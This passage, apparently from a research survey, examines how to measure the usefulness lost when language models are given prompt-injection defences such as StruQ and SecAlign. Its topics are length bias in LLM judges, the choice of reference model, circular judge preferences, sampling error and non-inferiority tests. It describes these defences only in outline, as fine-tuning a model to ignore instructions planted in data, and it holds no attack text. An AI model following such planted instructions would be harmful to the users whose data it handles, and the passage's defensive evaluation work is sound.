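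Refusals can also change the scores of answers that the defence did not alter. The filter from the earlier example blocks 25 requests and changes only those 25 raw scores. But the corrected score comes from a new fit to all 805 verdicts, so the estimated probabilities for the other 780 can shift.

If a defence only makes answers shorter, a judge biased towards longer answers will mark them down, and the raw score will instead overstate the loss of utility. The prompting experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, although it asked models to be concise rather than applying a defence. GPT-4 Turbo lost 27.1 points on the raw score and 8.1 on the corrected one, while Mixtral lost 4.6 and 0.7 respectively.

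Correcting for length can also increase the measured loss in points. Claude 2.1 lost 6.5 points raw and 7.1 corrected, because the correction raised its scores and widened the differences between them. As a share of the starting score, however, its loss was 41% raw and 28% corrected. A paper that gives only one of these figures could make the same change look mild or serious. Terseness can itself make answers less useful, as the 10.8% that people gave the concise answers suggests.

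Since either score can mislead on its own, a defence paper should report both, along with the mean answer length before and after the defence is applied. Work on preference training, which fine-tunes models on pairs of better and worse answers, already has examples of accounting for length. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) added a step that stops such training from rewarding length itself, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* compares models trained with and without word limits.

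| Change to the model | Mean length | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation, Llama 3 8B (Zhao and colleagues) | 2,169 → 1,942 characters | 42.3% → 42.4% | 41.9% → 44.3% |
| Word-limit training, Llama 3 8B (*Following Length Constraints in Instructions*) | 188 → 158 words | 7.8% → 7.2% | 13.9% → 15.7% |
| Word-limit training, Llama 2 70B Chat (same paper) | 218 → 242 words | 12.6% → 12.9% | 23.3% → 20.5% |

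In the last two rows, the model gets better by one score and worse by the other when the raw and corrected scores are compared, and a reader couldn't tell why without the lengths. If these had been defences, a paper could have claimed a small loss or a small gain in utility, depending on which column it used.

A drop in mean length can come from short refusals or from shorter answers overall. If a model that averages 300 words starts refusing a tenth of its requests in 20 words each, its mean falls to 272, the same as if every answer had become about 9% shorter. Counting the refusals distinguishes the two cases. Researchers can also recompute the corrected score on only the instructions that both versions of the model answered, so that short refusals can't distort the fit.

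## Comparing with a third model or with the undefended model

A win rate, raw or corrected, depends on whose answers serve as the reference. To measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness, researchers can score the defended and undefended models separately against a third model's answers and subtract one win rate from the other. Or they can compare the defended model's answers directly with the undefended model's. This gives a head-to-head win rate, where 50% means no measured change. The choice of method can determine whether a defence appears to make a model less useful. Two research teams tested the same two defences on the same model, each using a different method, and disagreed about whether usefulness had fallen.

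### What each design measures

Scoring against a third model puts the defended model on the same scale as other models. Luo and Han use this design, as do StruQ and SecAlign, the papers that introduced the two defences in dispute. Because the reference stays fixed, a reader can see whether a defended Llama still does better than an undefended Qwen. But the researcher has to infer how much utility the defence loses from two separate scores.

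The head-to-head design tests whether the model's answers are better with the defence or without it, which a developer wants to know when deciding whether to switch it on. Dang and colleagues used it for TERM, which won 50.5% of the preference against undefended Llama-3.1-8B, 51.9% against Qwen2.5-7B and 48.8% against Gemma-2-9B. They tested seven other defences the same way, and two of them, ROSE and Self-CD, scored below 3% on all three models. Both steer the model's choice of words by contrasting its predictions under different prompts.

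A head-to-head score doesn't measure how good the model was to begin with, so TERM's 51.9% on Qwen and 48.8% on Gemma don't show which defended model is more useful. A score near 50% could also mean that both versions are equally poor. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to relative scores in general in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, and they want every win rate accompanied by a test with known correct answers. TERM's results on Qwen support their view. The judge slightly preferred the defended model, but that model scored 87.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, down from 91.1% without the defence.

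Ranking two defences by their head-to-head scores against the undefended model is also an indirect comparison, with the undefended model as the third model.

### The dispute over StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign both defend against prompt injection by fine-tuning. They assume an application sends its instruction and its data, such as a retrieved web page, in separately marked fields, and they train the model to ignore instructions in the data. StruQ trains on examples with a planted instruction, where the correct answer follows only the real one. SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that follows the real instruction over one that follows the planted instruction. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on both defences.

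*StruQ* (2024) measures utility with version 1 of AlpacaEval. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) kept version 1's text-davinci-003 reference answers but used version 2's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, so their scores don't match either official leaderboard. They tested both defences on Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that StruQ lowered its win rate by about 4.5 points and SecAlign didn't lower it.

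In May 2025, Jia and colleagues reran AlpacaEval on the models the developers had released, with undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference. They argue that text-davinci-003 is too different from the defended models to compare directly, and that two equally bad models can both score high against a weak reference. They don't name the judge for their own runs. Their written formula gives the defended model no credit for a tie, which would push its score below 50% even without a real loss of utility, although AlpacaEval's software does give credit for ties.

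They also used two tests with known answers. OpenPromptInjection has 700 items, 100 from each of seven language tasks such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. MMLU-PI has 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. Both tests can also measure attacks, but the scores below come from clean prompts. The first column of results is from Chen and colleagues, and the other three are from Jia and colleagues.

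| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Win rate against the undefended model | OpenPromptInjection | MMLU-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.4% | 50% by definition | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| With StruQ | 80.8% | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| With SecAlign | 85.9% | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Benchmark scores fell by 0.10 to 0.17, which supports the critics' claim that both defences did some damage. But the benchmarks and the head-to-head scores rank the defences differently, as StruQ lost more heavily in the head-to-head comparisons and SecAlign lost more on OpenPromptInjection. The two methods may be measuring different kinds of harm, because the judge rated open-ended answers and the benchmarks mostly check short ones.

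The disagreement is smaller for defences built on the Llama-3-8B base model, which Meta hadn't yet trained to chat. The defences' developers made the undefended version themselves by fine-tuning the base model on ordinary instruction data. In head-to-head comparisons with this version, Jia and colleagues found win rates of 48.0% for StruQ and 55.0% for SecAlign, and smaller falls of 0.03 to 0.05 on the benchmarks. Against text-davinci-003, Chen and colleagues found win rates of 69.5% for the undefended version, 68.8% for StruQ and 68.9% for SecAlign. Both designs show little or no loss on this model.

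The training data may explain the difference. The defences' developers train on Cleaned Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The undefended version of the base model was trained on the same data, so that comparison mostly isolates the defence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's much richer instruction training, and further training on Alpaca-style answers could make it worse even without any planted instructions. Fine-tuning the chat model on the same data without the defence would separate the two effects, but neither team reports doing so. The combined loss is still the relevant measure for someone deciding whether to deploy the defended chat model.

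SecAlign has a higher head-to-head score on the base model (55.0%) than on the chat model (36.4%), but the defended chat model scores 17 points higher than the defended base model against text-davinci-003. A developer who chose between the two by head-to-head score would pick the one that does worse against the common reference. However, the defended base model did slightly better on both benchmarks.

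### The developers' own head-to-head tests

The version of the SecAlign paper published at a security conference in October 2025 includes a head-to-head test but doesn't address the critique. The developers ran the same defences on SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 prompts, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with the undefended model's when there was no attack. StruQ scored 18.9% and SecAlign 46.6%.

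The developers and the critics therefore report similar figures for StruQ on the chat model, 18.9% and 21.6% respectively. Chen and colleagues describe the loss as drastic and explain that the model often fails to respond to the legitimate instruction too. They had tuned StruQ's learning rate, so their version may differ from the one the critics downloaded.

For SecAlign, a win rate of 46.6% is a much smaller loss than 36.4%. The difference in prompts may explain part of the gap. SEP places its test injections inside a data field, but only 208 of the 805 AlpacaFarm instructions have one. Most of the critics' comparison therefore uses requests without a data field, and SecAlign's preference training leaves out such requests.

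In another test, the developers asked both versions to rewrite instructions more clearly. SecAlign had a 65.5% win rate against the undefended model, which often carried out the instruction instead of rewriting it. In a manual check of 50 cases, the undefended model treated the instruction as text to rewrite 16% of the time, while the SecAlign model did so 52% of the time. Head-to-head win rates for the same defence on the same chat model have thus been 36.4%, 46.6% and 65.5%, depending largely on the prompts.

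The developers have since moved on to Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model built with an improved version of the method. The original comparison is still useful because both sides published enough numbers to check how the choice of reference model affected the result.

### How a weak reference hides a loss

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into ratings, gives a first estimate of that effect. It assigns each competitor a strength *s* and assumes that the log-odds of winning equal the difference in strength:

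log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *s*_A − *s*_B

Here *p* is the probability that A beats B. The model term in the length correction has the same form. If the formula holds, the defended model's odds against a reference equal its odds against the undefended model multiplied by the undefended model's odds against the reference.

SecAlign's head-to-head win rate of 36.4% corresponds to odds of 0.364 to 0.636, or about 0.57. If the undefended model beats a weak reference 95% of the time, its odds are 19. Multiplying 19 by 0.57 gives odds of 10.9, or a win rate of 91.6%. The defended model would therefore score only 3.4 points lower than the undefended model against this reference, even though it clearly loses to the undefended model head-to-head. The table repeats the calculation for other references and for StruQ's rate of 21.6%.

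| Undefended model's win rate against the reference | Predicted with a head-to-head rate of 36.4% | Predicted with a head-to-head rate of 21.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91.6% (−3.4 points) | 84.0% (−11.0) |
| 85% | 76.4% (−8.6) | 61.0% (−24.0) |
| 50% | 36.4% (−13.6) | 21.6% (−28.4) |
| 25% | 16.0% (−9.0) | 8.4% (−16.6) |

A given difference in quality between two models shifts their win rates most when the reference model is about as good as they are, and less when it is much weaker or stronger. A five-point loss against text-davinci-003 can therefore reflect a larger drop in quality than a ten-point loss against a reference closer to the tested models' level.

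This calculation alone doesn't reconcile the two sets of results. Applying the critics' head-to-head rates to the undefended chat model's 85.4% gives predicted scores of 61.7% for StruQ and 77.0% for SecAlign, but Chen and colleagues measured 80.8% and 85.9%. Working backwards from their scores gives head-to-head rates of 41.8% and 51.0%, well above the 21.6% and 36.4% that the critics found.

The calculation applies the average win rate to every instruction, though, which can greatly understate the compression. Suppose the undefended model has a 99% chance of beating text-davinci-003 on 86% of the instructions and a 1% chance on the rest. These numbers are invented, but they average 85.3%, almost the same as the measured score. If StruQ's loss is applied to each instruction separately, odds of 99 to 1 fall to 27 to 1, which is a 96.5% chance of winning, and the 1% chances stay close to zero.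 The average falls by 2.3 points, to 83.0%. SecAlign's loss lowers it by only 0.7 points.

Under these conditions, both sides could be right, because the defended answers would be clearly worse than the originals but still good enough to beat a model from 2022 nearly every time. Whether that happened depends on how one-sided the individual verdicts were, which anyone with the saved verdicts could check. Answer length could also have played a part, because a judge biased towards long answers might rate a shortened answer below the original but still above text-davinci-003's. Neither paper reports mean answer lengths.

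### Why refusals behave differently

A weak reference shrinks the measured loss when a defence makes many answers slightly worse, but enlarges it when a defence ruins a few answers completely. Suppose an undefended model scores 95% against a weak reference, and a defence makes it refuse a tenth of its requests while leaving the other answers unchanged. If each refusal scores 1% against any opponent, the win rate against the weak reference drops to 85.6%, a loss of 9.4 points. The head-to-head win rate against the undefended model drops from 50% to 45.1%, a loss of 4.9 points.

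The loss against the weak reference is nearly twice as large because each refusal forfeits an almost certain win, whereas head to head it forfeits only the half-win that an unchanged answer would have earned. Based on the average of 45.1%, the Bradley-Terry formula would have predicted a drop of only one point against the weak reference.

Using both designs can therefore suggest what kind of harm a defence does. A large loss against a weak reference with a modest head-to-head loss suggests refusals or other outright failures. SecAlign on the chat model shows the reverse, with no loss against text-davinci-003 but a clear loss head to head. Widespread refusal is thus an unlikely explanation and a general decline in quality is more likely, although the two results come from different teams and possibly different judges.

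A weak reference can also reveal a severe general loss. Chen and colleagues reproduced BIPIA, an earlier fine-tuning defence, on Vicuna-7B. The model's win rate fell from 62.9% to 32.3%, while the version defended with SecAlign scored 61.9%. Either design is likely to show a loss this large, so the choice of reference matters most for defences whose developers claim almost no loss of utility.

### When preferences run in a circle

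Both the subtraction and the Bradley-Terry calculation assume that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. An LLM judge can break this rule. On some instruction, it might prefer the undefended answer to the defended one, the defended answer to the reference, and the reference to the undefended answer. Subtracting scores would then show that the defence improved the answer, while the head-to-head comparison would show that it made it worse.

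Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval's instructions. They used stored answers from 20 models, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. They picked sets of three models with different gaps in strength and counted the instructions on which the three verdicts contradicted each other.

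| Strength of the three models | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The third row resembles a defence study with a weak reference, since the defended and undefended models are close to each other and both are much better than the reference. The last row resembles a study whose reference is about as good as the model under test. With the stronger judge, using the closer reference roughly doubles the number of contradictions, from about 32 of the 805 instructions to 68. The researcher has to weigh these extra contradictions against compression, which is worst when the reference is weak.

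The contradictions arise partly because judges change their verdict when the answers swap places. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this in at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4 Turbo also produced contradictions on instructions where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that it applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are similar in quality, which can make its preferences circular. Adding a checklist to the prompt reduced the contradictions slightly, but asking the judge to reason step by step or allowing ties increased them.

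Most contradictions disappear in the averages. Across all 20 models, the researchers found no circles in the overall win rates when GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair in both orders. They found a few when it judged each pair once in a random order, as AlpacaEval normally does. Judging both orders also cut GPT-4 Turbo's contradictions on individual instructions by 17% to 44%, but it made GPT-3.5 Turbo's slightly more common.

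Smaller inconsistencies remained even in the averages. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 Turbo had a 50% win rate against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. If the preferences were transitive, GPT-4 Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the measured rate was 72%. If Claude 3 Opus were the defended version of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were the reference, subtracting the two models' win rates against GPT-4o would give a utility loss of 18 points, while the defended model's head-to-head win rate would be 22 points below 50%.

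A four-point deviation matters for a defence whose claimed loss of utility is two or three points. But it is far smaller than the gaps of about 15 and 20 points between the critics' head-to-head win rates and those implied by the developers' scores. This is one example, and other sets of models may deviate more, but compression seems to explain most of the StruQ and SecAlign dispute better than circular preferences do.

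Inconsistencies of this size can still change a ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each one in turn as the reference. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking, and on average two rankings agreed on the places of 61% of the models. Some of these changes were probably between models of nearly equal quality. Even so, two papers that use different references could rank the same two defences in opposite orders, even if neither paper contains a mistake.

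*ELSPR* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that non-transitivity severely undermines the verdicts of judges even as strong as GPT-4, and proposes removing circular preferences from the data used to train judges. The results on averages suggest that "severely" is too strong for an overall win rate from a good judge, though it may be fair for verdicts on single instructions or for a weak judge. Xu and colleagues tested only two judges, both now old, and none of their sets paired a model with its own defended version. The rate of non-transitivity is therefore unknown for the comparison that matters here.

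Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and the Bradley-Terry model estimates each one's strength from all the results. This raised the length-controlled ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. A round-robin of 20 models takes 190 pairings, so they also propose a tournament with fewer pairings, which matches each new model mainly with opponents of similar strength.

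To study one defence, a researcher needs only to compare each version of the model with the reference and the two versions with each other. The head-to-head pairing adds 805 comparisons to the usual subtraction of scores, or 1,610 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The researcher can then calculate the head-to-head rate implied by the two scores against the reference and compare it with the measured rate. A large mismatch means that the choice of reference makes the difference look smaller, that the loss falls on a few answers, or that the judge is inconsistent. The saved verdicts on individual instructions can help show which.

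## Sampling error and the smallest cost a test can detect

A win rate comes from a limited set of instructions, and another set of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. Chance alone can make a harmless defence appear to lower the win rate by two points, or hide a real two-point loss. The smallest loss a test can detect depends mostly on the number of instructions and on how the researcher compares the two models.

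### The error of a single win rate

The standard error is the typical gap between a measured win rate and the one that an unlimited supply of similar instructions would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it from how much the scores vary between instructions:

standard error = √( variance of the scores / *n* )

If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and the win rate is *p*, each verdict has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the standard error over *n* instructions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a win rate of 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, this is √(0.25/805), or about 1.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a measured 50% is compatible with true win rates from about 46.5% to 53.5%.

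The standard error of a win rate shrinks as the rate moves away from 50%. The version 1 leaderboard of *AlpacaEval* lists a standard error of 1.6 points for Vicuna-13B, at 70.4%, and 0.7 for GPT-4, at 95.3%. But a weak reference makes a loss harder to detect, because the loss shrinks faster than the error. In the earlier Bradley-Terry calculation, a defended model with a 36.4% win rate against the undefended model lost 13.6 points when the reference was as good as the undefended model, and 3.4 points when the undefended model beat the reference 95% of the time. The first loss is 7.7 times the standard error of the undefended score, and the second is 4.4 times.

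Continuous scores usually narrow the interval, because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than yes-or-no scores with the same average, unless every score is exactly 0 or 1. If the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, their variance would be 1/12 and the 95% interval would be about 2 points either way. Miller notes that Meta's report on Llama 3 used the yes-or-no formula even for fractional scores, which overstates the error.

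Neither version of the formula applies to the length-controlled win rate, which comes from a regression. A researcher can instead use the bootstrap, drawing 805 instructions at random with replacement, refitting the regression for both models, and recording the difference between their win rates each time. The spread of those differences over many draws estimates the sampling error.

### The error of a difference

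The utility cost is a difference between two win rates, so both errors matter. If the two models have about the same standard error, the error of the difference is:

standard error of the difference = standard error of one win rate × √( 2(1 − *r*) )

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same instructions. It is high when both models tend to win and lose on the same ones. The formula follows from the rule that the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. For 805 yes-or-no verdicts near 50%, it gives:

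| Correlation *r* | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.9 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.97 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the error of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to the error of a single score, which corresponds to *r* = 0.5. Wang used only tests that have correct answers, so the rule may not hold for win rates. A model and its defended version should also be more alike than two unrelated models, especially if the defence leaves most answers unchanged.

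In the earlier example, a filter blocks 25 of 805 requests. Suppose 12 of the 25 answers had been wins and the filter turns them all into losses, so the win rate falls by 1.5 points. If the analysis treats the two scores as independent, the 95% interval is ±4.9 points, and the fall can't be distinguished from noise. A paired analysis computes the standard error from the difference between the two scores on each instruction. Since 793 of these differences are zero, the interval is only ±0.8 points, which is narrow enough to detect the loss. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.97.

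A reader can't work out *r* from two published win rates, even with their standard errors. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired difference with its own standard error and the correlation. Without these, the reader has to guess *r* or assume it is 0, which may hide a real loss.

### How many comparisons a small loss requires

A power calculation gives the number of comparisons a study needs before it starts. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the loss is real, the test would find it statistically significant in 80% of repeated experiments. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the formula for a head-to-head comparison is:

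*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *d* is how far the true win rate is below 50%, as a fraction. For a fall of two percentage points, *n* is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.02², or about 4,900 yes-or-no comparisons.

| True head-to-head win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 49% | 19,600 |
| 48% | 4,900 |
| 47% | 2,200 |
| 45% | 785 |
| 40% | 196 |

In a head-to-head comparison, AlpacaEval can detect a fall of about five points but will usually miss a two-point fall. Detecting the smaller fall would take about 4,900 comparisons. These would cost only about 67 dollars at the original GPT-4 judge's price, but it would be harder to find the six times as many instructions they require.

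These figures assume that the judge picks a winner every time. With continuous scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, detecting a two-point fall would take about 1,600 comparisons. A filter that replaces 4% of the answers with refusals and leaves the rest unchanged also scores 48% head to head, but by the same formula, detecting that fall takes only about 190 comparisons, because the unchanged answers all tie. The approximation is rough with so few refusals, but AlpacaEval is clearly much better at detecting a few ruined answers than a slight decline in all of them.

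### Instructions, answers and verdicts as sources of noise

A win rate varies with the choice of instructions. It also varies between runs on the same instructions, because most models choose their words partly at random and the judge may give a different verdict on the same two answers. A standard error computed across 805 instructions already includes all three sources of noise, since each score depends on one answer and one verdict.

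Repeating the run on the same instructions only shows the variation in answers and verdicts. Wang warns that error bars based on the spread between repeated runs leave out the variation from the choice of instructions. Treating three runs of 805 instructions as 2,415 independent comparisons is also wrong, and would shrink the standard error at a 50% win rate from 1.8 points to 1.0. The researcher should average the three scores for each instruction and compute the standard error from the 805 averages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles both repeated answers and paired comparisons.

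Averaging several answers per question can still help a lot. In one of Miller's examples, where scores are yes-or-no and question difficulty is evenly spread, averaging two answers cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Wang estimates that averaging lowers the smallest significant difference in a paired test on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

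Luo and Han removed most of the randomness in the answers by setting the temperature to zero. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes how the model behaves and can increase the variation between questions. A temperature of zero makes more sense if the defended model will also run that way when deployed.

### How often judges contradict themselves

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 rate single answers from 1 to 7 and then rate a fifth of them again. The second rating matched the first for 86% of answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 84% by Llama-3.1-8B, and almost all the other pairs of ratings differed by one point. The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 8% and 12%, respectively, of the variance in the paired comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models and the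 prompts, so Kaplan concludes that more prompts would improve precision more than a better judge would.

Judges that have to pick a winner seem less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for the question. Setting the judge's temperature to zero lowered this to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The inconsistency was concentrated in about half the questions, mostly those on coding, writing and reasoning.

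Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes the test harsh but fairly close to a comparison between a model and its defended version. The order of the answers also varied between calls, so some flips probably reflect the judge's preference for one position. AlpacaEval keeps the order fixed for each instruction.

Yagubyan argues that such flips could reverse close rankings. The flips partly cancel in an average, though. Near a win rate of 50%, flip rates like these would account for at most about 43% of the variance in yes-or-no verdicts. Even a perfectly consistent judge would then narrow the 95% interval only from 3.5 points to about 2.6.

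Other studies find noticeable inconsistency too. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, called GPT-4o mini ten times per item and got intervals about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how well judges agreed with themselves over three runs on MT-Bench, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Llama 3.1 scored 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 0.507, both well below the usual standard of 0.8.

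In 2023 and 2024, AlpacaEval's developers measured how often a single verdict differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 14.6% for their original GPT-4 judge, 8.2% for Llama 3 70B and 34.3% for human annotators. A researcher who wants to repeat this measurement has to switch caching off.

Repeated calls to one judge can't show how much the result depends on the choice of judge or the wording of its prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small once these choices were counted as sources of error. Testing on more instructions doesn't remove this error. Using the same judge and prompt before and after the defence removes some of it, but systematic judge errors don't always cancel.

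### Comparing the undefended model with itself

A control run measures the noise directly. The researcher generates the undefended model's answers twice, with the same settings, and compares the two sets as if one came from a defended model. If the order of the answers is balanced, the true difference is zero, however biased the judge is. With 805 yes-or-no verdicts, the head-to-head score should fall between 46.5% and 53.5% in about 95% of control runs. If the control scores 48.5% and the defended model 48%, there is little reason to think the defence lowered the score.

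Kaplan ran this control on 220 prompts with Qwen2.5-7B. The two sets of ratings differed on average by 0.05 points on the seven-point scale, with a 95% interval that included zero. But the difference on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.94, compared with 0.26 for re-rating the same text. On nine of 40 harder problems with checkable answers, the unmodified model got a different result when it was run again.

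The second set of answers is also useful in the main comparison. In a pilot with only one set, a weak answer from the unmodified model made every modified version look better on that prompt, and the versions' scores had a correlation of 0.49. When Kaplan compared each version with the average of two sets, the correlation dropped to 0.12. A study that tests fifteen defences against a single set of undefended answers has the same weakness, since an unusually good set would make all fifteen appear to reduce utility.

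As another control, to check for software bugs, Kaplan included a speed-up technique that provably leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. It exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. Kaplan says most of the method carries over to safety filtering, where the equivalent control might be a filter whose threshold is set so that it never blocks anything. If the score still drops, something other than blocking is responsible.

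### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no cost"

Small studies rarely find significant differences, even when real ones exist. TERM's three head-to-head scores, for example, ranged from 48.8% to 51.9%. If each came from 805 yes-or-no verdicts, none differs significantly from 50%, but the lowest is compatible with anything from a two-point gain to a loss of nearly five points.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that compressing a model had left its quality essentially unchanged. None came with a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as unchanged. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In most of them, the difference was not statistically significant, but the data could not rule out a difference of two points or more.

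A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as a margin set before the experiment. The margin is the largest loss the researcher would accept. At the usual 5% level, the defence passes if the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin. An equivalence test also checks whether the data rule out a large gain, but ruling out a gain rarely matters for a defence.

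Suppose the margin is 3 points, and the win rate over 805 yes-or-no verdicts falls from 40.0% to 38.8%, a loss of 1.2 points. The conclusion depends on the correlation between the two models' results:

| Correlation | 95% interval for the loss | Upper limit for the test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.2 to 4.6 points | 4.0 points | Fails; no significant loss either |
| 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.7 points | 2.5 points | Passes; no significant loss |
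| 0.97 | 0.4 to 2.0 points | 1.9 points | Passes; a significant but acceptable loss |

A paper could report "no significant difference" for either of the first two rows, but only the second supports a claim that the defence causes little loss of utility. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, gives an example of the last row. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the margin of 10.

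With a head-to-head margin of 2 points, a harmless defence needs about 3,900 yes-or-no comparisons to have an 80% chance of passing. With 805 comparisons, the margin must be at least about 4.4 points to give the same chance. Singh uses the formula behind these figures for two-sided equivalence tests, where it gives only about 60% power when the true difference is zero, so Singh's sample sizes are too small for those tests.

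*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies an equivalence test to a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on 635 paired items, with a 5-point margin set in advance. A set-up built on GPT-5.3-chat passed the test for equivalence to GPT-5.2. It would have needed a 7-point margin to pass against Claude Opus 4.6, so the paper reports only near-parity with that model. The best set-up built on GPT-4.1 failed the test and would have needed a 12-point margin. Each model answered each item only once, at zero temperature, so the intervals don't account for randomness in the answers.

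Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can always find one that the defence passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) computes margins from its data but treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be, and calls a result inconclusive when the limit is too large. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies the same idea to changes in safety behaviour, reporting a finding of no change together with the largest change that could have gone undetected.

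The margin also has to suit the reference. In the Bradley-Terry example, a 4-point margin against the weak reference would accept a model that clearly loses head to head. A head-to-head margin is easier to interpret.

### Percentage points and per cent

Papers give losses in percentage points or relative to the undefended score, and some write "%" for either. Compression papers often report "recovery", which is the new score as a share of the old one. A fall from 40% to 38% is a loss of 2 percentage points, a relative loss of 5%, and a recovery of 95%.

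Whether a difference is reported in points or as a share of the undefended score matters most when win rates are low. With 805 yes-or-no verdicts and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for a difference is about 2.8 points either way at win rates of both 20% and 80%. That is 14% of the undefended score at a win rate of 20%, and 3.5% at 80%.

Luo and Han report a 73.3% win rate for undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a loss of under 1% for Prompt Guard, which would be less than about 0.7 percentage points at that win rate. A paired test on 805 instructions might detect a loss that small from a filter that leaves nearly all answers unchanged, but not from a defence that rewrites every answer. The 10% limit that Luo and Han considered would allow a loss of 7.3 points for that model, but only 2 points for a model that starts at 20%.

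## How closely LLM judges match human preferences

Testing on more instructions makes a win rate more precise, but it can't make the judge's preferences match people's. "LLM judges agree with humans" can mean that, in single comparisons, the judge usually picks the answer that most people picked. The share of comparisons on which it does so is called human agreement. Thephrase can also mean that the judge and people rank a set of models in nearly the same order. Researchers measure this with the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical.

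A judge can do fairly well on single comparisons but rank models badly. *AlpacaEval* tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. The rule matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, only seven percentage points less often than the GPT-4 judge. But its rank correlation with people was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4. *AlpacaEval* warns against relying on these correlations because they cover only nine models.

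### AlpacaEval's test on single comparisons

The developers took about 650 instructions, each with a pair of answers, and collected four human labels for each pair from a pool of 16 crowd-workers. To measure how well one person predicts the others, they held out each label in turn, compared it with the majority of the other three, and averaged the results over all labels. They then repeated the calculation with each judge's verdict in place of the held-out label.

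| Annotator | Human agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 1's judge | 69.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, probably version 2's judge | 65.7% |
| One person | 65.7% |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% |

The third row is marked "probably" because no row in the published table is named after version 2's default judge, although according to the text above the table it is included. Two rows share the name of a different GPT-4 Turbo judge that explains its reasoning. One took 1,989 seconds per 1,000 comparisons, while the other took 228 and cost about two-thirds as much. Version 2's judge replies with a single token, so the faster row is most likely the missing one. If so, the current default agrees with people less often than the judge it replaced.

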